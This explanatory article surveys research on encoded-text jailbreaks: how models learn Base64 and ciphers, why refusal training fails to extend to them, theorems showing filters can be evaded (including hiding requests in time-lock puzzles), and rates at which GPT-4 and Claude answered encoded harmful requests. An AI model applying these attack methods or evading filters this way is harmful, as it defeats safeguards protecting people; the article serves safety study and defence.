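# When safety training lags new capabilities: encoded text and other newly acquired skills

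## How language models come to read encoded text, and how they are trained to refuse

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models and train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon. The models also learn skills that nobody set out to teach them, such as reading codes and simple ciphers. Refusal training does not always keep up with these skills, so a model may understand a request in a form that the training never covered, and answer it. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) named this failure mismatched generalization in *Jailbroken*, and encoded text has been a standard test case since.

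### The stages of training

Language models are first pretrained on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. During pretraining, the training program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions of the text. Developers choose the text but not the skills the model learns from it, which can include anything that helps with prediction, from French grammar to the layout of a spreadsheet.

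The result is a model that continues text. If someone types a question, it may well add more questions, as if continuing a page of exam problems. Developers change this through instruction tuning, in which they train the model further on requests paired with good answers until it responds to a request by carrying it out.

In safety training, a model learns to refuse harmful requests and to behave within set limits. Wei and colleagues say developers typically do this by training the model further on people's preferences between answers, or on feedback from another AI system. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, studied one published recipe that trains a model first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then through reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. A developer can put refusals into more than one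 of those steps, so safety training is not always a single, separate stage.

Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, probably in large part because pretraining data takes less work to collect. A web crawl picks up forum posts, source code and tables of Morse code without anyone deciding to include them. A refusal example needs a harmful request and a judgment on the reply, and people mostly write such requests in ordinary sentences. Wei and colleagues inferred that the safety data for GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two leading models of spring 2023, probably contained no instructions in Base64, a common way of writing computer data as letters and digits. They could query the models but could not see the training data.

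### Encodings and ciphers

An encoding is any reversible rewriting of text. Morse code is one, and so is swapping ordinary letters for look-alikes from another alphabet. A cipher is an encoding whose purpose is to hide the content. Here is one harmless phrase in three forms:

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Plain text | Good morning |
| Base64 | R29vZCBtb3JuaW5n |
| Letter-shift cipher (13 places) | Tbbq zbeavat |

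The letter shift, or Caesar cipher, moves every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. A shift of thirteen is usually called ROT13. Each letter always becomes the same other letter, as G becomes T in ROT13, so a list of 26 pairs is enough to undo it.

Base64 takes more work. Programmers use it to send data through systems that accept only plain characters, and anyone who recognises it can decode it. *Base64Bench*, a small benchmark that a researcher in the MATS programme built in October 2025, briefly describes the procedure. The encoder takes three bytes, which for English text means three letters, splits their 24 bits into four groups of six, and replaces each group with one of 64 characters. The first three letters of the phrase above, "Goo", become 010001 110110 111101 101111, which become R, 2, 9 and v. The two o's are encoded differently because the splits fall in the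 middle of letters. A model that decodes Base64 must therefore either memorise a great many fragments or learn something like the calculation.

### Four routes to decoding

The first route is pretraining. The blog post *LLMs Understand Base64* proposes that models learn Base64 because the web contains plenty of it, and understanding it helps them predict the pages where it appears. Base64Bench offers some evidence on whether models remember encodings or calculate them. The benchmark has 1,700 strings of 34 types, from common words to random keys, and models had to encode and decode them without tools or written reasoning. The smallest models handled some common words but failed on random strings, which suggests memory. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, perfectly decoded 58% of random strings about 130 characters long. It is very unlikely to have seen those strings before, so at least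 part of its skill looks like calculation.

A model can also decode a cipher step by step, if it has learned the rule, by writing out its reasoning before it answers. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, Sweigart (2026) sent several chatbots a one-sentence request in ROT13 to reply with a certain name. In its visible reasoning, DeepSeek guessed that the text was ROT13, converted it letter by letter, and checked that the letters formed English words. It then greeted the user by the right name. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro also gave the right name. Each model was tested on only one sentence, so the test only demonstrates that a model can decode a cipher this way.

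Examples in the prompt are a third source. A user supplies a few pairs of plain and encoded text, and the model infers the rule from them, though this has limits. In tests for *Rashid* (2026), a study of how models learn a language from the prompt alone, a model received Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French text disguised by an unfamiliar letter substitution. It consistently misidentified the hidden language as English. Its attempts at deciphering were close to random, scoring below 5 on BLEU, which measures overlap with the correct text on a scale from 0 to 100. *Rashid* concludes that any success the model had on such text came from learning the disguised language as if it were a new one. If that is right, a model can do some useful work on encoded text without recovering the original, and a test of decoding alone would miss this ability.

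The last way a model can read encoded text is by running code. Many models now work as agents, which can write a program, run it and read the output. Decoding Base64 then takes one line of code, which makes no errors even on long passages. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) uses cipher tasks to study when an agent should use a tool. The easy tasks use ROT13 and Morse code for short words, while the hard ones use four scrambled alphabets that the model has never seen and so cannot have learned in pretraining.

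### CipherBank and the measurement of decoding

The basic measure is the decoding rate, the share of harmless encoded prompts that a model reads correctly. Li, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *CipherBank*, measured something close to it on a large scale. They wrote 262 short texts imitating private data, such as a sentence with a name, a birth date and a passport number, and put each through nine ciphers, for 2,358 problems in all. The model saw three worked examples and then had to decode a new text. Only an exact match, character for character, counted as correct. These are some of the scores, in percent:

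| Model | ROT13 | Polybius | Reversed text | Vigenère | Average, nine ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.2 | 72.9 | 63.9 | 1.9 | 45.1 |
| o1 | 59.9 | 79.4 | 14.9 | 7.3 | 40.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.3 | 44.3 | 10.7 | 0.4 | 25.9 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 38.2 | 0.4 | 25.2 | 0.8 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Polybius replaces each letter with its coordinates in a grid. Vigenère shifts each letter by an amount that varies according to a keyword, and every model failed at it almost completely. OpenAI's o1 read most of the Polybius texts but could rarely restore text written backwards, although reversal is in the benchmark's easiest class. Performance varies across encodings in ways that are hard to predict, so testers should be cautious about generalizing from a model's results on one encoding to another.

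Some of these scores also come more from guessing than from decoding. Li and colleagues noticed that models often wrote a synonym instead of the exact word, as if they had decoded part of a sentence and filled in the rest from context. To check, they added noise to the 40 texts with the most predictable wording, so that context helped less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 59.2% to 25.1%, and o1-mini's from 24.3% to 5.8%.

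The noise test helps show whether a model applies the rule. That may be the wrong standard for safety, because a model that guesses half the words of a request correctly has still understood the request. Exact-match scoring counts such partial decoding as failure. On Base64Bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 75.9% of items exactly right across encoding and decoding, but came within about 5% of the correct string on 91.6%.

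### Skills that a test fails to bring out

A low score can mean that the model lacks the skill or that the tester did not bring it out. Evaluators call bringing out a skill "elicitation". When Li and colleagues told models which cipher each CipherBank problem used, DeepSeek-R1's score rose by 31.8 points and o1-mini's by 14.5, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose by only 5.3. R1 could evidently already apply many of the cipher rules but had been failing to recognise which one it needed.

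A tester writing on the blog of Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, describes trying for months to get frontier models to solve an important unsolved cipher, without a verified solution. The tester then gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a simple goal, some encouragement and a suggestion to look up its own successes in mathematics, and the model produced an answer. Claude Fable 5.1 was newer than the earlier models as well as differently prompted, so we can't tell from this account how much the prompting contributed.

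Safety measures can hide a skill if a careless tester records a refusal or a filtered response as a failure to decode. Base64Bench has no scores for Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4.5 because these models too often declined the task or triggered Anthropic's output filters. The benchmark's author suspected they would have scored highest. In April 2026, a filter on Claude Opus 4.6 also paused a chat in response to Sweigart's greeting in ROT13.

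### Decoding ability in 2026

The models in the CipherBank table date from 2024 and the first weeks of 2025, so the table no longer reflects what current models can do. The case study *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI* tested GPT-5.2 on old postcards written in simple ciphers, mostly letter substitutions. The model did most of the work acceptably, including reading the handwriting from a picture.

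Agents that run code have gone much further. In *CryptanalysisBench*, Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) gave five models the source code of real encryption and signature schemes, most of them rejected candidates for American standards, and asked for working attacks. Of the 49 schemes with a known practical break, the weakest model broke 65% and the strongest 86%. Fluri and colleagues class as a toy the Vigenère cipher, which defeated every model in CipherBank. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that in the autumn an engineer used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read a coded 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. The keeper of a well-known online list of unsolved ciphers told the reporters that AI had cracked most of them since mid-September. Those that remain mostly have too little surrounding material to work from.

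Breaking an unknown cipher is harder than reading an encoded prompt, because the prompt's sender wants the model to understand it and can name or explain the encoding. A model that can use code to break unknown ciphers can therefore probably read encoded prompts without much trouble.

It is less certain how well the newest models read encoded text without tools or written reasoning. The Base64Bench scores are a year old and probably too low for current models. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues estimated how long a task a model can complete without writing out any steps, measured by the time a person would need. That length has doubled roughly every year since 2019 and was about three minutes for GPT-5.5. Their tests cover many subjects, so the trend is only indirect evidence about ciphers.

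Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested four small open models, with seven to eight billion parameters, that can each run on a single graphics card. All four could read text in look-alike letters, with decoding rates between 0.88 and 0.98, but none could read Base64. Whether a language model can read Base64 in 2026 therefore depends on the model, and anyone making a claim about encoded prompts has to specify the model, the encoding and the available tools.

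### Jailbreaks, refusals and guards

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to do what its training taught it to refuse. Wei and colleagues sorted replies to such inputs into three groups: refusals, on-topic answers to the harmful request, and unclear cases, including replies from a model that did not understand the prompt. They did not grade the answers for accuracy or quality, and other researchers use different criteria for what counts as a harmful answer.

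This sorting gives two rates. The refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model declines, and the attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. For harmful requests in plain English, the attack success rate is roughly 100% minus the refusal rate, but this doesn't hold for encoded prompts. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in Base64, refuses 40, answers 10 and replies to the other 50 with nonsense. Its attack success rate is only 10%, in large part because it handles Base64 poorly.

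Many deployed systems add a guard model, a separate model that screens the main model's inputs or outputs. Llama Guard and WildGuard are two that anyone can download. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to test a guard model, which is to send it a collection of attacks and measure the share that gets past. Researchers also call this share an attack success rate, although the main model may still refuse a prompt that the guard lets through.

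## Theoretical reasons why safety training can fall behind ability

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why safety-trained models still answer some harmful requests. Only one involves skills that safety training has missed, but an encoded prompt can exploit both weaknesses at once.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

The aims of pretraining, instruction tuning and safety training usually agree, but some prompts make them conflict. Wei and colleagues call this failure competing objectives. For example, a harmful request may include innocent-looking style instructions that the model cannot follow while refusing in its usual way. The model has learned to follow such instructions, and it has learned from pretraining that text that begins agreeably rarely turns into a refusal. If these habits outweigh its safety training, it answers the harmful request.

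In mismatched generalization, a skill extends to inputs that safety training does not reach. GPT-4's ability to follow instructions carried over to Base64 better than its refusals did. The encoded request is so unlike the examples in safety training that it may not trigger a refusal at all, so nothing has to outweigh one. Wei and colleagues also list requests for unusual output formats and prompts that contain many unrelated requests as examples.

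A developer can in principle repair mismatched generalization by extending safety training to more kinds of input. Competing objectives are harder to train away, because the conflict is part of what training rewards. Wei and colleagues point to InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose training method GPT-4 builds on. In simplified form, that training maximised:

reward for good answers − β × drift from the earlier model + γ × success at predicting pretraining text

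The developer chooses the weights β and γ. The last two terms keep the model fluent, but they also preserve behaviors from before safety training, including some that make it less likely to refuse.

Published tests of encoded prompts often mix the two failures. They wrap the encoded request in instructions for handling it, which can themselves change the model's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues checked this by putting unencoded requests in the same wrapper. The wrapper was the main reason that refusals stopped depending on whether a request was harmful in two of their four models, and the altered letters were the main reason in a third. A change in refusals on encoded prompts therefore does not by itself establish mismatched generalization.

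### Scale and safety-capability parity

Making a model larger does not change its training objective, so Wei and colleagues saw no reason to expect scale to remove competing objectives. They thought it could make mismatched generalization worse, because a larger model trained on more text picks up more skills, and its refusals may not extend to the inputs those skills let it understand. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand Base64 requests, while the more capable GPT-4 understood them and answered some that it refused in English.

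Wei and colleagues also guessed that GPT-5 might follow instructions in ROT13, which GPT-4 could not do reliably. GPT-5.2 read the ROT13 greeting in Sweigart's test, which is limited evidence that they were right about the skill, but a greeting can't show whether the model also refuses harmful requests written in ROT13.

Their argument is that scale alone may worsen the mismatch if developers do not extend safety training to match. A developer who does extend it could end up with a smaller gap than before. Evidence that newer models are harder to jailbreak would therefore not refute this argument, only the cruder claim that greater ability always makes a model less safe.

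Extending safety training one kind of prompt at a time can leave a model vulnerable to other kinds. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, and there is some evidence that Anthropic had trained it against harmful role play. But it still answered harmful requests in other forms.

Wei and colleagues concluded that developers may need safety-capability parity, meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a guard model that cannot decode Base64 cannot recognise a harmful request written in it. People who label a model's replies for training have a similar problem with encoded replies if they have no help decoding them.

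"As sophisticated" could mean having the same decoding skills, the same computing power or the same ability to reason about consequences. A small guard model with a Base64 decoder has parity for Base64 and perhaps for nothing else. Parity may also not be enough, because a safety mechanism has to apply the relevant skill as well as have access to it. GPT-4's refusal training and its knowledge of Base64 were in the same network, so there was no gap in ability between them, but the model still answered some encoded requests.

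### The gap as a set of inputs

Simple set notation makes the argument easier to examine. Let R be the set of inputs that a model can read well enough to answer. Let S be the set of inputs that its safety training covers, in the sense that the model refuses harmful requests among them and answers harmless ones. The gap is then

G = R \ S

or everything in R that is not in S.

An encoded request outside R is of little use to an attacker. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) left ROT13 attacks out of its results because none of the models could decode ROT13. If a later version of one of those models learns to decode it, ROT13 requests will enter R, and they will also enter the gap unless the model's refusals extend to them at the same time.

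The gap can grow quickly because a sender can put one encoding on top of another. Ten encodings give 10 forms with one layer, 10 × 10 = 100 with two and 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 with three, for a total of 1,110. An eleventh encoding raises the total to 11 + 121 + 1,331 = 1,463, so one new skill adds 353 forms. Wei and colleagues were describing this kind of growth when they warned of a "combinatorially growing attack surface".

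These totals are upper limits because some combinations are redundant. Applying ROT13 twice gives back the plain text, and two letter shifts in a row are equivalent to a single shift. The model also has to decode every layer. If it decodes each one correctly 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it decodes three layers correctly only 51% of the time. An agent that decodes by running code would lose almost no accuracy, so stacked encodings matter more for agents than for models that decode unaided.

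How much safety training a developer needs depends on how refusals generalize as well as on the number of forms. If refusals learned on 20 forms carry over to the other 1,090, the task is manageable, but if each form needs its own examples, the developer will never catch up. Only experiments can establish how refusals generalize.

The set model is circular and explains nothing if researchers define S as whatever the model handles correctly, because every failure on a readable input then falls in the gap by definition. To test the set model, they have to predict S in advance, for instance from the safety training data. Wei and colleagues could not do this for GPT-4 or Claude, and they describe their confirmation of the hypothesis as indirect.

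Real models also lack sharp boundaries, so it helps to think in probabilities. Suppose a model understands 90% of harmful prompts in some encoding and refuses 70% of those it understands. It then answers 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%, of them. If it learns to understand all of them and still refuses 70%, the share it answers rises to 30%. But if better understanding also raises its refusal rate to 90%, that share falls to 10%. The disagreement about new skills is largely about whether better understanding raises refusal rates.

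### Overload as a rival explanation

Safety training might apply to encoded requests and still fail, because decoding them takes up capacity the model would otherwise use to judge whether they are harmful. In their attack paper *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2025) found that models do worse on other tasks as an encoding becomes more complicated, and proposed that the models also get worse at judging harm.

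The idea is plausible because a language model does a limited amount of computation for each fragment of text it writes. If it answers an encoded request directly, it has to use the same computation to decode the request, compose a reply and judge whether to reply at all.

Coverage and overload predict different results in several tests:

| Test | If coverage is the problem | If overload is the problem |
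|---|---|---|
| Easy encoding that safety training left out | Refusals fall | Refusals hold |
| Hard encoding that safety training included | Refusals hold | Refusals fall |
| More practice on harmless encoded text | Little change | Refusals recover |
| Plain English request plus a demanding second task | Little change | Refusals fall |
| Model writes out the decoded request before answering | Refusals recover | Refusals recover |

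Having the model decode the request first can't separate the explanations, because it both turns the request into plain English, which safety training covers, and finishes the work of decoding before the model answers. Adding a second task to a plain request is not a clean test either, because an odd mixture of tasks may itself lie outside safety training. Wei and colleagues count such prompts as cases of mismatched generalization.

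A training experiment would better distinguish overload from coverage. Researchers could invent an encoding, teach a model to read it, and make two copies. One copy would get further practice on harmless encoded text, and the other would get the same amount of encoded text with refusals of harmful requests mixed in. Both copies should become safer by about the same amount if overload is the problem, because decoding becomes easier for both, but only the copy that saw refusals should improve much if coverage is the problem. The researchers would have to confirm that the two copies decode at similar rates, since a difference in reading ability could otherwise be mistaken for a difference in safety.

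They would also need harmless requests in the test. A model might learn to refuse everything in the new encoding, harmful or not, which would raise its refusal rate. The harm gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on matched harmless ones, shows when this has happened. One of the models Zhang and colleagues tested refused 99% of both kinds of request in look-alike letters, so its harm gap was zero. They did not establish why its refusals had stopped depending on harm, and they withdrew an attempted explanation based on the models' internal workings.

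Both explanations may be right for different encodings. Overload is unlikely to explain failures on an encoding that a model reads as fluently as English, but it is more plausible for a complicated cipher that the model has just learned from examples in the prompt.

### Two theorems on outside filters

A guard model is one kind of outside filter, and two theoretical papers set limits on what such filters can do.

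Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider a filter that reads a model's outputs and blocks those with forbidden meanings. They require that any encoded version of a forbidden text also be forbidden if the recipient can decode it. They assume that the model can carry out any reversible rewriting a user describes, and that the filter lacks the information to identify which one the user has in mind.

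Under these assumptions, the filter must block everything or allow everything. Suppose it forbids some text y and allows some text z. A reversible rewriting can always turn y into z, for example by swapping these two texts and leaving all others unchanged. The text z could therefore be an encoding of y, sent to a user who knows how to swap them back. By the requirement on encoded texts, the filter must then forbid z as well. The same reasoning applies to every other allowed text, so a filter that forbids any text must forbid them all.

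The proof is so general because it permits any rewriting. It even allows a code in which a certain weather report stands for a certain bomb recipe, though a user could hardly set up that code without already having the recipe. Glukhov and colleagues accept that a real attacker would need a rewriting that works without knowing the output in advance, and they suggest encryption. But encrypted text usually looks like gibberish, so a filter could block unreadable text, although this would also block some harmless uses.

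The theorem also covers only outputs. But the user has to describe the rewriting to the model, and a filter that reads the whole conversation has access to this description. Glukhov and colleagues argue separately that the description may be a computer program, and that Rice's theorem rules out any general procedure for deciding whether a program's behaviour falls into a forbidden class. They concede that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but the long struggle to detect malicious software suggests that the problem is hard in practice too.

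*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines prompt filters with much less computing power than the model. Its main theorem depends on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of time to solve, even for someone with many computers. In a well-known kind, the solver squares a number many times in a row and gives the remainder after division by n, the product of two secret primes.

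For example, squaring 2 ten times gives 2 to the power 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 77. A solver who knows only the number 77 has to do all ten squarings to find that remainder. The maker of the puzzle knows that 77 is 7 × 11, so they can divide 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, keep the remainder, 4, and calculate 2 to the power 4, which is 16. With very large primes and a great many squarings, the maker still gets the answer quickly, while everyone else has to do the squarings one by one.

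In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request so that only solving such a puzzle unlocks it. The attacker then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and recover the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model lacks the time to solve the puzzle, and it cannot tell this prompt from an innocent one.

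The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers would accept, and that innocent prompts vary enough to leave room for a hidden message. It proves only that some model of this kind exists. Ball and colleagues construct one that searches its prompts for hidden puzzles and carries out whatever it finds. They admit that its behaviour may be contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them.

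They also prove versions for stronger filters. If the attacker shares a secret key with the model, or uses the model's public key, then no filter that runs in feasible time can pick out the harmful prompts, even if it has more computing power than the model. These versions need a model that cooperates with the attacker. Another theorem describes a situation in which no efficient filter can tell harmful outputs from safe ones, even if it runs for longer than the model.

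These results rule out a guarantee that a filter will stop every harmful prompt, but a filter that must fail on some specially constructed prompt may still stop nearly every harmful prompt that people actually send. Base64, unlike a time-lock puzzle, takes almost no computation to decode, so a small filter with a decoder can handle it. The main theorem supports giving a filter as much computing power as the model only where attackers design their prompts to exploit a gap between the two. It also doesn't cover filters with access to the model's internals.

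Neither paper rules out that a model able to decode a request can also judge it. Ball and colleagues' model can read the harmful request once it has solved the puzzle, and it answers because they designed it to. Another model could refuse at that point. Ball and colleagues conclude that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment, which is a reason to build judgment into the model.

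### The case that refusal attaches to meaning

Safety training may teach a model to refuse harmful meanings in any form. If so, a model that learns to read a new encoding will also recognise harmful requests written in it, and R and S will grow together. Developers would then have much less need to add refusals for each new skill.

Research on languages gives this argument some support. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. Researchers can average these numbers separately over harmful and harmless prompts, then subtract one average from the other. The result is called a refusal direction, because removing it makes many models stop refusing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, calculated it from English prompts and removed it while models processed harmful requests in 14 languages. Compliance rose sharply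 in all of them. Directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai prompts had much the same effect. Refusal therefore seems to rely on a shared mechanism across quite different languages and scripts, as expected if it depends on meaning.

A shared refusal mechanism doesn't help if a request fails to activate it. Wang and colleagues found that the three models they examined most closely complied with between 57% and 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba, even before the refusal direction was removed. They attribute such failures to a weaker internal separation between harmful and harmless prompts. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) tested Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and found that the direction transfers reliably only from languages in which safety training already works at least partly.

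Ciphers offer a more direct test, because researchers can control when a model learns one. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal numbers, to detect harmful content in plain text. They then tested it on text in five ciphers that the model, Llama 3.1 8B, could not read. The probe scored about 60% on AUROC, which measures how well it ranks harmful texts above harmless ones. Guessing scores 50%. After the researchers trained the model to read the ciphers, the same probe scored up to 98.85%, compared with 99.90% on plain text.

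This is good evidence that a model can develop an internal signal of harm when it learns to decode a text, but not that it will refuse. He and colleagues measured what their probe could detect, and they had trained the model on the ciphers to imitate an attacker trying to get around its refusals.

A model can have an internal signal that a request is harmful and still answer it. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, studied three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages that are common on the web, but 43.9% in those that are rare there. A direction learned from the common languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the rare ones, but the harmful prompts scored lower on it and so were less likely to reach the level associated with refusal. Artificially strengthening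 the signal restored many of the refusals.

How much of the signal survives depends on which harmless prompts researchers use for comparison. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) used harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones on the surface, such as a question that uses a violent word innocently. Replacing easier prompts with these lowered one model's AUROC, which ranges from 0 to 1, by 0.003 in English and by 0.276 in low-resource languages. Some probes that seem to detect harm may therefore detect little more than a sensitive topic. *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, found both kinds of failure: in some conditions the signal of harm was present but did not lead to refusal, and in others the signal itself broke down.

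Models can also fail at an earlier step, working out what a request means. Bin Safi (2026), in *Recoverable but Unused*, tested whether ten open models could identify the meaning of rewritten harmful requests, such as Arabic in Latin letters, by choosing among four similar options. Qwen3-4B was right in 78.5% of trials with Arabic in Latin letters, but it refused only 5% of those requests, compared with 94% in Arabic script. The ten models seldom gave harmful answers instead, and most of their replies to Arabic in Latin letters were off topic. They could recover the meaning when asked for it, but often didn't do so while answering.

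This complicates the definition of R, because a model may be able to read an input but fail to do so when answering it. It also counts against the simplest version of mismatched generalization, which predicts that models will give harmful answers to the requests they no longer refuse. Bin Safi had five of the models decode each request and then answer their own decoding, and refusals rose in 11 of 15 combinations of model and rewriting. But the models had at most 27 billion parameters, and Bin Safi does not claim that larger ones behave the same way. A model that reads rewritten text fluently might give harmful answers where these models wandered off topic.

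Models may also learn to refuse based on a request's meaning only if the training method encourages it. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* reports that ordinary refusal training leads models to rely on superficial features of a prompt. When the researchers drew several replies to an unfamiliar attack and kept the best one, safety improved considerably, which suggests that the models had relevant knowledge but did not use it consistently. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches models the text of safety rules and trains them to reason about those rules before answering. The company regards this as an example of how better capabilities can improve safety, according to a passage quoted in the blog post *On Deliberative Alignment*. A model trained this way can apply the rules to the meaning of an encoded request if it decodes the request while reasoning, though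 that advantage may shrink when it has to answer without reasoning first.

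## Experiments comparing models that can and cannot decode

In 2023, two research teams sent encoded harmful requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, then OpenAI's main chat models. GPT-4 could read several encodings that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not, so comparing them let the teams test whether a model becomes less safe when it learns to read an encoding. Both teams got far more harmful answers from GPT-4. The models are now several generations old, and these rates don't describe current models, but much of the later work on encoded prompts builds on these experiments.

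### The Base64 test of spring 2023

Wei and colleagues collected their data in late April and early May 2023. Their first set of 32 harmful requests combined all 16 examples from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 with 16 adapted from Anthropic's records of people trying to get harmful answers from its models. Developers had used such examples to guide safety training, so a model should have been especially likely to refuse them. For the second set, GPT-4 wrote 500 candidates, and the researchers removed near-duplicates and anything that GPT-4 or Claude v1.3 would answer without a jailbreak, which left 317 requests.

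The researchers presented each of the 32 requests in 30 ways, but tried only the three most successful ways on the larger set of 317, because queries cost money and they labelled every answer by hand. Base64 alone was not among the top three, so it was tested on only 32 requests per model. Two of the top three combined Base64 with other techniques, and GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 86% and 93% of the 317 requests when these combinations were used. This shows that the smaller set was not unusually easy to attack, but it doesn't show how much of the success was due to Base64.

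The researchers sorted the answers by hand into harmful answers, refusals and unclear replies, because many answers were encoded, often with mistakes. In one unclear case, a model received a ROT13 request for websites that sell unlicensed guns, misread a word and recommended websites for unlicensed fonts.

These are the results for the main Base64 prompt and for the same requests in plain English, in percent:

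| Model | Form of request | Harmful | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Plain English | 3 | 97 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Base64 | 3 | 6 | 91 |
| GPT-4 | Plain English | 3 | 94 | 3 |
| GPT-4 | Base64 | 34 | 66 | 0 |
| Claude v1.3 | Plain English | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Claude v1.3 | Base64 | 38 | 56 | 6 |

The three models behaved almost identically in English. In Base64, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave mostly unclear replies, while GPT-4 always either refused or gave a harmful answer.

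Wei and colleagues also asked each model one harmless question, whose answer was "unicorn". GPT-4 answered it correctly in Base64 and GPT-3.5 Turbo did not, as we would expect if only GPT-4 could read Base64. But Claude v1.3 also got it wrong, even though it gave harmful answers to 38% of the other requests when given the same kind of prompt. Claude must have read those requests well enough to answer on topic, so failing a single question is weak evidence that a model cannot read an encoding.

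### Separating reading from complying

The attack success rate on encoded requests is the product of two shares, one for reading and one for complying:

attack success rate = share of requests read × share of those requests that get a harmful answer

Wei and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of both. Out of 32 Base64 requests, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave 1 harmful answer, 2 refusals and 29 unclear replies. GPT-4 gave 11 harmful answers, 21 refusals and no unclear replies. If we assume that a model read a request whenever it refused or gave a harmful answer, and failed to read it whenever the reply was unclear, then:

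GPT-3.5 Turbo: 3/32 × 1/3 = 1/32

GPT-4: 32/32 × 11/32 = 11/32

Both models gave harmful answers to about a third of the requests they decoded. If GPT-3.5 Turbo had decoded all 32 requests and complied at the same rate, it would have given 10 or 11 harmful answers, about as many as GPT-4. This suggests that GPT-3.5 Turbo seemed safe in Base64 mainly because it failed to decode requests, rather than because it was more cautious than GPT-4.

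The same calculation for ROT13 gives similar shares:

| Model | Encoding | Harmful | Refused | Unclear | Harmful share of readable requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Base64 | 1 | 2 | 29 | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | ROT13 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Claude v1.3 | Base64 | 12 | 18 | 2 | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| Claude v1.3 | ROT13 | 1 | 2 | 29 | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| GPT-4 | Base64 | 11 | 21 | 0 | 11 of 32 (34%) |
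| GPT-4 | ROT13 | 5 | 7 | 20 | 5 of 12 (42%) |

The number of readable requests varies from 3 to 32, but the share that got harmful answers stays between 25% and 42%. The share is much lower for leetspeak, which swaps some letters for similar-looking digits and symbols, at 5 of the 93 requests that the three models seem to have read. Leetspeak may be close enough to ordinary English for safety training to apply to it.

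GPT-3.5 Turbo read only three Base64 requests, far too few to establish how cautious it was in Base64. A standard 95% confidence interval for its 1 out of 3 runs from about 1% to 91%, compared with about 19% to 53% for GPT-4's 11 out of 32. GPT-3.5 Turbo could therefore have been much more or much less cautious than GPT-4 about the requests it read.

It is also unclear which requests GPT-3.5 Turbo read. When the prompt gave no instructions about the reply, it refused 17 of the 32 Base64 requests, although it failed the harmless question in that version too. It may have refused because the text was in Base64, without understanding it. If it refused two requests in the main version for the same reason, it read one request and complied with it. Unclear replies don't show whether a model read the request either, because a model can work out what a request means and still reply off topic, as Bin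 Safi found in 2026.

### GPT-4 compared with itself

Comparing GPT-4's answers to the same 32 requests in English and in Base64 gives better evidence for mismatched generalization. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 1 request in English and to 11 in Base64. It seems to have read nearly all of them in both forms, so a difference in reading can't explain the increase, which is also too large to be due to chance.

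The encoding was only part of the reason. When Wei and colleagues sent the Base64 text with no instructions, GPT-4 gave 5 harmful answers and Claude v1.3 gave 1. When they kept the instructions about the reply but wrote the request in plain English, GPT-4 gave 2 and Claude v1.3 gave 1. With both the encoding and the instructions, GPT-4 gave 11 and Claude v1.3 gave 12. Neither had much effect alone, and GPT-4's increase from 1 to 5 could easily be chance. The main Base64 result therefore probably combines mismatched generalization with competing objectives.

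GPT-4 seems to have decoded the requests it refused. In one published example, it wrote out the decoded request, which was about money laundering, and then refused to help.

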